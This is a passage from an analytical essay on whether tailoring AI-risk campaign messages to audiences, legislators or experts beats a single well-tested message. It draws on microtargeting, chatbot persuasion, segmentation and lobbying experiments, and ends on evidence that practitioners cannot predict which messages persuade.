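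Sending people the wrong leaflet also reduces the gain from tailoring. If the campaign guesses who is a parent from purchased data and is right three times in four, tailoring raises support by 2.75 points, which halves the advantage over a single leaflet. A leaflet through the door may also reach several people who would each have responded better to a different one.

### Tests against the best single message

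Researchers should compare tailored messages with the single best message sent to everyone, because that is what a campaign would normally do if it didn't tailor. Ben Tappin and four colleagues made this comparison in a 2023 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they made video adverts for two policies, an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. More than 23,000 people saw either one advert or only basic information about the policy. The researchers then trained a machine learning model on the results to predict which advert would work best on whom.

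In a second phase with more than 5,000 participants, some saw the advert that had done best overall, some saw one picked at random, and some saw one the model picked for them. Choosing the advert by a single attribute, such as party, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advert. The researchers measured this advantage with new data from the second phase, so the winner's curse can't explain it.

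This is good evidence for simple tailoring. If a campaign's best leaflet raised support by 2.5 points, a 70% improvement would bring that to about 4.3, a much bigger gain than in the invented example. The evidence can be consistent with the finding that groups mostly respond alike, because a modest difference between groups can change which of several nearly tied adverts works best.

But the advantage differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. A campaign about AI therefore can't assume it would gain 70%. At $2.50 per participant, the first phase would have cost about $58,000, or $29,000 per policy.

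Choosing adverts by up to four attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, did no better than choosing by one. People who share a party may differ little in which advert suits them, or they may differ in ways that even a sample of 23,000 people is too small to reveal. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that a company selling goods on Facebook can see who buys them and keep improving its targeting, while a political campaign rarely gets reliable information about how people voted.

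Microtargeting by AI does little better. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on persuasion by chatbots, covering 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 AI models. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included this information and nine facts about the person, such as age and party, or used a second model to pick the reply it predicted would best persuade that person.

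Conversations without personalisation moved opinion by about 8.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% more, and no personalisation method added more than a point in any experiment. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

Personalisation made the chatbot conversations slightly more persuasive, but it might help a leaflet more. Even without personal data, a chatbot can respond to what the person types, so the non-personalised conversations were already tailored to some extent. In the same study, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. Some of that difference could come from the model adapting to the person.

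*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored and generic written messages in two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. OpenAI's GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. Some participants read a single generic message, some read one adapted to their traits and beliefs, and others had one of two kinds of conversation with the model.

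Tailored and generic messages moved opinion by roughly the same amount, although Argyle and colleagues had predicted that tailored ones would do better. Most effects in the study were between 2.5 and 4 points, and the results were much the same whatever view people started with. Some groups were easier to persuade than others, but within a group the kinds of message generally did not differ significantly. A campaign choosing between leaflets would find that the same one won in each group, as in the invented case, or that they came close to a tie.

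The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. If the generic message moved opinion by 3 points and the tailored one by 4, tailoring would be a third more effective, but the researchers would probably have missed the difference. They acknowledge that small gains are possible, and that some hard-to-obtain information might make tailoring work better.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) compared GPT-4 messages tailored to participants' own attributes with messages tailored to attributes they didn't have and with the model's best untargeted message. All three kinds persuaded people, but the correctly tailored messages had no overall advantage over the untargeted one. The mismatched messages are a useful check because a tailored message can persuade people simply by being well written. If it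 works equally well on people it wasn't written for, matching it to its audience didn't make it more persuasive.

Tailoring may do better on other subjects. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* examined messages encouraging people to choose efficient light bulbs. The best single message, about energy independence, gave an average energy intensity of 1.88, where lower is better. Choosing messages by 20 personal characteristics lowered that to an estimated 1.84, but using only ten improved on the single message by just 0.01. A campaign would therefore have to learn 20 things about each person to get most of the benefit.

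### Seven hundred tests of matching

Psychologists have a stronger case for tailoring. For decades they have studied whether messages persuade better when they match people's motives (their goals, needs and values). For example, a charity looking for volunteers might tell someone who wants company that they will meet people, and tell an altruist that they will help society.

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experimental tests of matching messages to people's motivations, with 206,482 participants. Matched messages were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.20 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.22) across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. On a yes-or-no question with support near 60%, that correlation means a gap of about 20 percentage points between matched and unmatched messages. Other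 kinds of matching, such as by age or by beliefs that don't involve values, usually have average correlations below 0.10.

Moral reframing applies the same idea to politics by arguing for a policy in terms of its opponents' moral values. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued in 2013 that environmental campaigns mostly appeal to concerns about harm and care, which liberals emphasise more than conservatives do. When they gave Americans a message about keeping nature pure, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared. In 2015 they reported similar results on other subjects. For instance, conservatives were more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are patriotic Americans.

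A campaign for AI safety testing could try moral reframing by telling liberals that unsafe systems will hurt vulnerable people and telling conservatives that they threaten the nation. This may not work, since some later attempts have not reproduced the environmental finding. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, a doctoral thesis based on large online experiments, found that the differences between groups predicted by moral reframing were unreliable and varied from issue to issue. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the chatbot study, reports that instructing models to use facts and evidence increased persuasion more than instructing them to use moral reframing. This is only indirect evidence, because the study didn't test whether a particular argument fitted a particular person's values.

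Some recent research on AI-written adverts also favours tailoring. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) call the benefits of tailoring well established. They found that adverts tailored to personality kept a persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

### A match compared with what?

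An average correlation of 0.20 seems hard to reconcile with a gain of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. The most likely explanation is that the studies compare matched messages with different alternatives. Many matching studies use a message that suits somebody else, while the political tests use a good message for everybody.

*Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) has since tried to separate the benefit of matching a message to people's motives from the harm of a mismatch. It distinguishes messages that support a person's motives, conflict with them or do neither. In the first experiment, 689 Americans read about an imaginary volunteer organisation. The description persuaded people much less if it clashed with their reasons for volunteering, especially the reasons they cared about most. In the second, 1,101 liberals, moderates and conservatives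 read political appeals. Appeals to the other side's values reduced persuasion more than appeals to people's own side's values increased it.

Suppose a neutral leaflet about AI raises support for safety testing by 3 points in both parties. A leaflet matched to the reader's own political values raises it by 3.5 points, and one that appeals to the other side's values raises it by only 1. A study that compares the matched leaflet with the mismatched one will report an advantage of 2.5 points, but a campaign that switches from the neutral leaflet to the matched one gains half a point.

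The same numbers show how accurate the delivery has to be. If the campaign sends the right leaflet to a share *p* of readers and the wrong one to the rest, tailoring beats the neutral leaflet only if:

3.5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 3

So *p* has to be above 80%. A campaign that guesses people's politics from their postcode may well do worse than that, in which case one neutral leaflet would persuade more people.

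The 2022 meta-analysis supports this explanation, since matching had a larger effect in studies whose comparison message conflicted with people's motives. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) includes an experiment with this kind of comparison. Participants rated AI-written messages for politicians as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. Someone one standard deviation more liberal than average would have given about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician using a liberal message than to one using a conservative message. The experiment apparently didn't include a neutral message in that comparison, so it doesn't show how a matched message would have done against one meant for everybody.

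Matching effects were also larger when researchers created a motive than when they measured one people already had. An experimenter can get participants thinking about the distant future and then show them message B. A campaign can seldom do that, though it can sometimes choose when people see its message. The meta-analysis found larger effects from matching a message to people's situation than from matching it to lasting differences between people. This suggests that handing out a leaflet about AI and jobs at a careers fair might work better than targeting people with anxious personalities.

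Researchers have also measured different outcomes. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports that matching adverts to personality had a small but consistent effect across four studies, and calculates that it would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. It counts people as persuaded if their rating of the advert passes the midpoint of a five-point scale, which measures how persuasive they found the advert, not whether their views changed.

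Small studies may also have inflated the average effect of matching, as with the general rules of persuasion that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed. The 702 tests averaged only about 290 participants each.

Defenders of matching could reply that the political tests tailored messages to the wrong things, since age and party are only rough guides to what people want. That objection applies somewhat to the study by Argyle and colleagues, but less to the chatbot study, in which the models could read people's own explanations of their views and tailoring still added less than a point. On balance, the evidence suggests that a badly matched message can do real damage and that a well-matched one has a modest advantage over a good general message. The test by Tappin and colleagues is the main reason to think the advantage is sometimes larger.

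### Twenty segments in five countries

The most detailed proposal for choosing audiences for AI risk messages comes from the same paper as the MaxDiff test. Trippenbach and colleagues used segmentation, which divides a population into groups by their attitudes or traits. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Fifteen of the questions asked people to place themselves on a slider between two opposite statements.

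The analysts first put all the answers on a common scale, then used principal component analysis, which combines answers that tend to go together into a smaller set of uncorrelated indices. Without this step, a subject covered by five similar questions would have counted five times. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the respondents as a mix of bell-shaped clusters and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each one. They assigned everyone to their most likely cluster.

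Adding clouds makes the model fit better even when the extra ones mean nothing, so the analysts chose the number with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = *k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*)

Here, *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, *n* is the number of respondents, and *L* measures how well the model fits. Lower scores are better, so adding a segment helps only if it improves the fit enough to offset the extra quantities to estimate. This led to twenty segments, with an average of about 500 respondents each.

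If opinions vary smoothly but unevenly, with many people near one end of a scale and a long tail towards the other, the model needs several bell curves to describe that single spread of opinion. The twenty segments therefore don't have to be twenty kinds of people, though they may still be a convenient summary.

The researchers then picked out five segments whose members were more likely to take civic action and were also either more concerned about some aspect of AI or more likely to think their jobs were exposed to it. They describe two in detail. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people across the five countries, use AI a lot, are well educated and often join protests. They are twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million, tend to be richer, somewhat older and socially progressive. They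 worry less about their own jobs, but are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

Nothing in the paper shows that any segment responds to a message differently from the others, so it doesn't support a campaign sending World Guardians message B, about future generations, and everyone else message A. The survey measured what people worry about, not how messages affect them. The message test came four months later, with a separate sample of Americans, and the paper reports the test's results by traits such as age and vote, not by segment.

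The invented figures in this table show how a segment can have very different concerns and still need the same leaflet.

| | World Guardians | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about future generations | 60% | 31% |
| Support safety testing, no leaflet | 75% | 58% |
| Support after message A | 78% | 61% |
| Support after message B | 77% | 60% |

World Guardians worry about future generations almost twice as much as other people, but message A leads by a point in both columns. One possible reason is that message B tells World Guardians what they already think. Message B could also work better on World Guardians than on others, if only people who care about future generations respond to an argument about them. To find out, the campaign would have to randomly assign people within each segment to one of the two leaflets or a control group.

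Trippenbach and colleagues call these segments the easiest to mobilise. The segments are worried and politically active because the researchers selected them for those traits. Past activity is a sensible predictor of future activity, but people who already go to protests may keep going without being sent a message.

### The young, the old and Trump voters

The message test offers little support for tailoring messages by age, sex or vote. Trippenbach and colleagues report that messages about jobs and children did best throughout the American public. Even people without children ranked the children theme second. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

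There were some exceptions. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, and people over 65 were the keenest on messages about jobs and children.

Most of these statements can be read in two ways. People aged 25 to 34 might prefer the inequality theme to every other theme, or they might just like it more than other age groups do. Only the first reading clearly gives a campaign a reason to tailor its messages, because under the second, this group could still like the jobs theme better. The claim that jobs and children did best in every group fits the second reading.

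Like the rest of the MaxDiff ranking, this shows that groups have similar preferences, not that the messages affect them equally. Conservatives and liberals raised different doubts in Engagious' dial tests, but a leaflet could answer both sets on one page.

A campaign could instead spend the money on more drafts. The best of the 18 messages in the earlier example was about 1.8 points better than average, several times the gain from tailoring messages to parents and to everyone else. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaigners are drawn to personalisation and neglect the larger differences between adverts. Stafford also thinks they are bad at judging how an advert will affect people unlike themselves, and suggests that young, highly political staff can mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. If so, staff have even more reason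 to test a leaflet they write for an audience they don't belong to.

### One leaflet, different addresses

A campaign can treat audiences differently without writing each of them a different message, for example by choosing whom to reach. Suppose message A raises support by 5 points among people who have never heard its argument and by 1 point among people who have, and each group makes up half the public. Mailing 10,000 copies to people chosen at random would win about 300 supporters, while mailing them all to people new to the argument would win about 500. This kind of targeting only requires that groups respond to the message by different amounts, whether or not the same message works best for all of them.

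Working America used its early experiments to choose voters in this way. Kalla and Broockman add that follow-up studies found the same voters still persuadable up to election day. If that had changed, the campaign would have been acting on results that were out of date by the time it had analysed them.

The AI segments could be useful here too, particularly for getting people to act. If a leaflet increases petition signatures by a tenth in every segment, it adds 1 percentage point where 10% would have signed anyway and 0.1 points where 1% would have. A campaign collecting signatures would then do well to start with World Guardians, who often sign petitions. A campaign trying to build a majority for safety testing might do better with other segments, since so many World Guardians already want more regulation.

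Tailoring the messenger is more promising than tailoring the argument, because a party's name can move its supporters and its opponents in opposite directions. Suppose an unsigned leaflet raises support by 3 points in both parties, while one signed by a senator raises it by 4 points in the senator's party and lowers it by 2 in the other. Sending each party a leaflet signed by one of its own senators would raise support by one point more than the unsigned leaflet. That gain would disappear if one reader in six got the other party's version. Less partisan messengers carry less risk and probably less benefit. For example, a trade union could send its members the same leaflet that a parents' group sends to parents.

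A mismatched appeal can do a lot of harm, so campaigns also have good reason to avoid putting people off. Often they can do this by removing the offending passage from a single leaflet instead of writing several versions. If a joke about a president irritates half the readers, the campaign can cut the joke. It needs separate leaflets only when the passage that irritates one group persuades another, and even then it should compare both leaflets with a neutral version.

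Reframing an argument to appeal to opponents can put off supporters. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research which found that liberals were less willing to share a cause they agreed with on social media if the message relied on conservative values. A leaflet that presents AI safety testing as a patriotic duty might win over some conservatives, but if the campaign's liberal supporters won't pass it on, the campaign would have to deliver it to conservatives itself.

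## Do results from the public carry over to policymakers and experts?

Legislators decide whether safety testing becomes mandatory, so a campaign can win over the public and still get no law. Nearly all tests of AI risk messages have used members of the public. A campaign that lobbies with the winning message from such a test assumes that legislators respond to it as the public does.

### Why a legislator might respond differently

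Unlike a survey participant who ticks "support" for a law, a legislator who backs it may annoy party leaders, donors or a large local employer, and will have to defend the decision later. A message could therefore convince a legislator that AI is dangerous without changing how they vote.

A message also has to get past a legislator's staff. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting British parliamentarians on behalf of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Their offices often have two to five staff to cover every subject. A staffer who finds a warning about extinction absurd can delete it before the legislator sees it. A campaigner who gets a meeting will probably want another, where they can answer objections but may also be challenged on anything they exaggerated.

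Legislators know more about politics than most voters, but not necessarily more about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from American counties, cities and townships for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. About 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their job, and 30% felt adequately informed. An argument that is new to the public may be just as new to these officials.

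There are also too few legislators for a precise test. If all 650 members of the House of Commons took part in an experiment and half of them read message A, the standard error of its estimated effect would be about 3.8 percentage points if support were near 60%. The true effect would have to be about 11 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In practice, few legislators take part. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed a survey about AI to 7,355 American state legislators, and 129 offices answered, or fewer than 2%.

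### The same experiment on elites and the public

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer published a meta-analysis of 26 studies that each ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the public in 39 of 162 comparisons (24%), and in 19 (12%) after correcting for multiple comparisons. Kertzer concluded that the gaps between elites and the public are smaller than scholars had thought.

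Kertzer also compared the two groups' answers to 1,504 foreign policy questions from surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between their answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after adjustment for demographic traits. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from their demographics rather than from the experience of holding power.

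A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large if the study was small, as with the comparison of men and women. Suppose message A raises support for safety testing by 3 points among the public and by 13 points among legislators. A researcher tests it on 2,000 members of the public and 100 legislators, with half of each group assigned to a control group. The standard error of the gap is about 10 points, so the researcher has only a 17% chance of finding a significant difference.

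Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reanalysed the experiments. They dropped 23 effects that came from placebos or had nothing to do with politics, and combined similar ones, which left 90 pairs. The share with a significant gap after correction rose from 12% to 23%. They judged that Kertzer's result still held, but noted that only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. These low numbers matter because a message that affects neither group will seem to work equally well on both.

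The gap between elites and the public was significant in 43% of cases where the treatment had moved the public and in 63% of cases where it had moved elites. The winner's curse probably inflates these figures, because the chance variation that makes a small group's effect significant also widens its gap with the public. Guntermann and Lenz consider the numbers too small for strong conclusions.

Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, also found little difference between the public and local politicians or state legislators in five experiments. But those experiments measured how willing people were to entrench their own party's power, which is quite different from how they react to a leaflet.

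The campaign can reasonably start by assuming that message A moves legislators in the same direction as voters, but it has much less reason to assume that the effect is the same size. Asking both groups the same question also removes much of what sets legislators apart, because no legislator's seat depends on the answer.

### Six emails to 7,300 offices

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that tested messages about AI on legislators at work. In late 2021, the researchers and a non-partisan AI think tank sent each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six emails, chosen at random. They also invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

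The six emails combined three kinds of content with two frames, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethical and social consequences. Some emails told a story, such as the growing rivalry between the United States and China, or how Robert Williams was wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet. The control emails described the think tank and linked to its website.

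Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone clicked a link to the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it. Their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the control emails. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one in both parties. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did states with less experience of AI legislation.

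These are relative increases. For instance, if 5% of offices engaged with the control emails, 6.4% engaged with the expert information and 6.7% with the stories. With about 2,400 offices receiving each kind of content, the 95% interval for that 0.3-point gap would run from about −1.1 to 1.7 points. The experiment found no clear difference between stories and expert information, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

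Some of the increase over the control emails may be because offices that received a story or a fact sheet had something about AI to click on, while the control emails offered only an organisation's website.

Schiff and Schiff call the stories as persuasive as expert information, but they measured interest, which comes before any of the steps from concern to action. A legislator who thinks AI regulation is foolish might click to see what its supporters are saying, and the person who clicked may have been a staffer. To learn about votes, the researchers would have had to track how the same offices voted on the next AI bill and compare the votes by which email each office had received. Even then, if an email gets only one or two more offices in a hundred to click, its effect on votes would probably be too small to detect.

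Neither frame concerned catastrophe, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT's release. The experiment is decent evidence that legislators won't pay less attention to a story than to a fact sheet, but it doesn't help the campaign choose between message A and message B.

### The same briefing from two people

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, recorded whether legislators publicly supported a measure, an outcome closer to a vote. They ran four experiments with three lobbyists between 2016 and 2018, and none of the lobbyists had a detectable effect.

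The first experiment involved 81 members of a Southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on the subject visited legislators in their offices and briefed each of them on four randomly chosen bills. An employee of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to a different random group. Legislators cosponsored a bill 16.3% of the time when they heard nothing about it, 13.5% after a briefing from the campaigner, and 26.7% after one from the staffer.

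The other three experiments each involved about 200 legislators in a Northern state. A lobbyist for a private college, and later the president of a colleges' trade association, emailed the legislators to ask for a supportive tweet and gave some of them information about student aid or building grants. In the first of the three, 1.4% of those who got the information tweeted (about three tweets), compared with 2.9% of those who got only the request (about six). The next year, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted.

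There are too few tweets to detect a small effect, but enough to rule out a large one. Camp and colleagues had looked for an effect like the one in a 2022 study by Grose and colleagues, where lobbying legislators' staff raised public support by 12 points. In that study, the lobbying worked only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner.

Camp and colleagues conclude that information can influence legislators, but that legislators are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. This contrast is less certain than it looks from the raw figures, because the staffer happened to brief legislators on more popular bills. Adjusting for this cut the staffer's effect from 10 points to 4, and with only 116 combinations of legislator and bill in that group, the standard error is probably not much smaller than 4 points. The staffer's effect is more believable because an earlier experiment with the same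 person found a gain of about 5 points, but it is harder to say whether the campaigner really did worse.

If legislators do discount lobbyists, message A could contain the right argument and still fail because it carries the campaign's name. A test on the public would not detect this if participants had never heard of the campaign or if the test left its name off.

### What officials already think

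A message can change fewer minds if much of its audience already agrees with it. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys. Among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. About 72% thought that regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair would benefit the country.

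ChatGPT was released between the surveys, which may explain much of the rise, though two surveys aren't enough to prove that. The rise is six times the 3-point effect of message A. If events change officials' views this much, the timing of a campaign could matter more than its wording.

The 129 offices that answered Jacobson and colleagues' survey in late 2021 and early 2022 leaned the same way. Given two options, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and 65% preferred to start regulating immediately. The parties hardly differed on either question. Because the response rate was below 2%, the legislators who took part may have been unusually interested in AI, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

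Democrats and Republicans agreed about the problem but not the solution, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Jacobson and colleagues also traced five bills through three state legislatures. An Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial met resistance while its supporters talked about racial bias. It passed unanimously after they switched to talking about transparency and removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. A Colorado bill on AI in insurance pricing centred on racial discrimination and passed on a party-line vote.

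In Idaho, the sponsors changed the bill as well as the argument for it, so nobody can tell how much the new frame contributed to the result. Still, the cases suggest that in a legislature a frame can turn a technical bill into part of a dispute the parties are already having, an effect that a survey of individual readers won't detect.

### Over a hundred signatures and no control group

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings to members of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, or their staff. ControlAI asked the members to sign a statement saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Those who sign also ask Britain to deliver the binding regulation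 it has promised.

By February 2026, more than 100 had signed. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counts 125 by May, including 93 at Westminster, and estimates that 48.5% of those who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. The writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names supporters including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. These supporters signed publicly and have reputations to lose. When ControlAI first showed the statement to a number of MPs and staffers, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The signatures show, without the need for a control group, that this prediction was wrong.

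But 48.5% doesn't measure the effect of a briefing, because parliamentarians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more worried about it than those who don't. Some would have signed without a briefing if ControlAI had emailed them the statement, as others did.

ControlAI could have measured the effect by inviting parliamentarians in random order. Suppose it invites 200 and leaves another 200 for later. Of the first group, 80 accept and 40 of those sign, while nobody else in the group does, so 20% of the group has signed. In the second group, 16 people (8%) hear about the statement and sign anyway. The invitations have raised signing by 12 points. If an invitation changes nothing unless it leads to a meeting, the effect of a meeting is:

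effect of a meeting = 12 points / share who accept = 12 / 0.4 = 30 points

Half of those who attended signed, but the meetings caused only three-fifths of those signatures.

Even this comparison would be imperfect, because parliamentarians talk to each other. García Martínez reports that after the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing colleagues and the campaign spread more easily. If invited members recruit members who are still waiting, signing rises in both groups and the experiment understates the effect. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development. lgonza attributes roughly five to ten signatures to constituents' emails to their representatives.

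Without a control group, lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, while Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45. The campaigns asked for different things in different decades, so the comparison is only loose evidence that ControlAI's small team worked unusually fast. It provides no evidence about the message, because none of the eight campaigned for AI regulation with a different argument. Members might have signed because they were worried about extinction or national security, or because of the government's promise, and a statement about children might have attracted more or fewer of them.

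Signing also commits a member to less than legislating does. In March 2026, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House had not considered it when lgonza wrote.

### Reaching legislators through voters

Instead of briefing legislators, the campaign could persuade voters and rely on them to pressure legislators. For this to work, legislators have to notice that opinion has changed and expect to gain or lose something as a result.

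Policymakers may not notice when a message changes public opinion. Broockman and Skovron (2013), in *What Politicians Believe About Their Constituents*, asked nearly 2,000 candidates for state legislatures what people in their districts thought. Actual opinion explained only a modest share of the differences in the candidates' answers, and candidates tended to overestimate how conservative their districts were. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, found in surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites that they overestimated how isolationist the public was. Legislators who misjudge their districts this badly are unlikely to detect a 3-point rise in support for safety testing.

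The campaign could tell legislators what their constituents think. In *Elite Political Ignorance*, Elmendorf and Wood cite experiments in which legislators changed their votes after learning their constituents' preferences. However, in a study reported in 2021, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators a summary of opinion in their districts. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better at judging their constituents' opinions afterwards. A poll might change votes if legislators take it in, but the campaign can't count on that.

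For public opinion to influence legislators, they have to know what voters think and also believe that voters care. How much voters care depends on salience, which is how important they think an issue is compared with other issues. Suppose a district has 40,000 voters, and 63% of them support safety testing. Only 1,200 would choose a candidate because of it, 800 in favour of testing and 400 against, so a candidate who backs testing gains a net 400 votes. If one message persuades another 1,200 people to support testing but they still vote on the economy, the candidate's net gain stays at 400. If a different message changes nobody's opinion but leads 400 existing supporters to vote on the issue, the net gain doubles to 800.

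A test that asks only about support would rank these two messages in the wrong order for this purpose. The campaign would need to ask how people rank AI against other issues, or whether AI would lead them to vote against a candidate they otherwise liked. Who starts to care also matters. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians when setting their agendas, and that politically engaged partisans have more influence than other constituents.

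Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page analysed 1,779 proposed changes to American policy. Once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, they found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on which changes went through. If that is right, winning over the general public does very little by itself to change policy.

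Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. In 2017, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals in the same data. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. By this account average citizens often get what they want, but that might be because policy follows the rich, who happen to agree with them.

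A 2012 study by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips is more useful for a campaign because it compares issues. American state policies matched majority opinion only about half the time, but followed it more closely on more salient issues. The study was observational, and salient issues differ from obscure ones in other ways that could explain the result. Still, it suggests that raising support for safety testing from 60% to 63% may achieve little while few people care about AI regulation.

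Making people care about an issue also carries a risk, because party leaders have more reason to take sides when an issue is prominent. Voters may then follow their party, as in the experiment on offshore drilling.

### What experts think of the sender

The elites Kertzer studied did not represent AI researchers, who are a different audience from legislators. Most AI researchers have probably heard the main arguments about extinction many times, and this pretreatment would leave a leaflet little room to change their views, though it could still change their opinion of whoever wrote it.

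Suppose the campaign tests a third leaflet, which says AI will certainly kill everyone within five years, and it beats message A by 2 points among voters. A researcher who thinks the danger is real but uncertain will see that the leaflet claims more than anyone knows. If a legislator then asks that researcher about the campaign, the campaign could lose the legislator's vote because of the answer, and the survey of voters would not show that loss.

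Legislators do consult experts. Jacobson and colleagues asked them to rank seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social implications, and on average both parties ranked academics and think tanks second. Six academics supported a Colorado bill on facial recognition, and it won more Republican votes than the insurance bill had a year earlier, when there were no academic witnesses. The bills differed in other ways, so the academics may not be the reason.

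García Martínez advises campaigners never to change their message to please a party, because lawmakers will notice the inconsistency and stop trusting them. The advice is plausible and comes from long practice, but nobody tested it in those meetings. The outcomes reported by Schiff and Schiff and by Camp and colleagues do not show whether a message changed legislators' trust in its sender.

In a 2017 experiment, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans statements by a climate scientist that ranged from reporting a finding to advocating a policy. The scientist's credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants. This is some evidence that advocacy by itself doesn't destroy trust, but the participants were members of the public, who would have trouble spotting an exaggeration.

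To test the effect on experts, the campaign could send message A to one random group of AI researchers and the more extreme leaflet to another, then ask both groups how much they would trust the campaign's next briefing. Unlike a legislature, the field has many thousands of members, so the campaign could recruit a sample large enough to detect a moderate loss of trust.

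## When is a message test still worth running, and how should it be designed?

A campaign that skips the test still has to choose a leaflet by somebody's judgement. A test is worth running only if it improves on that choice by enough to justify its cost.

### Guessing which message works

Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes how David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and two colleagues tested that judgement. They collected 172 written messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. They randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three of the issues or to a control group, then asked everyone's opinions. Separately, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted how well the messages would do. Of the practitioners, 91% said they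 were directly involved in developing messages.

Practitioners and members of the public both predicted the messages' effects barely better than chance. The public overestimated the effects and expected larger ones than the practitioners did. After the researchers adjusted for that, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Neither experience nor expertise in an issue improved the predictions.

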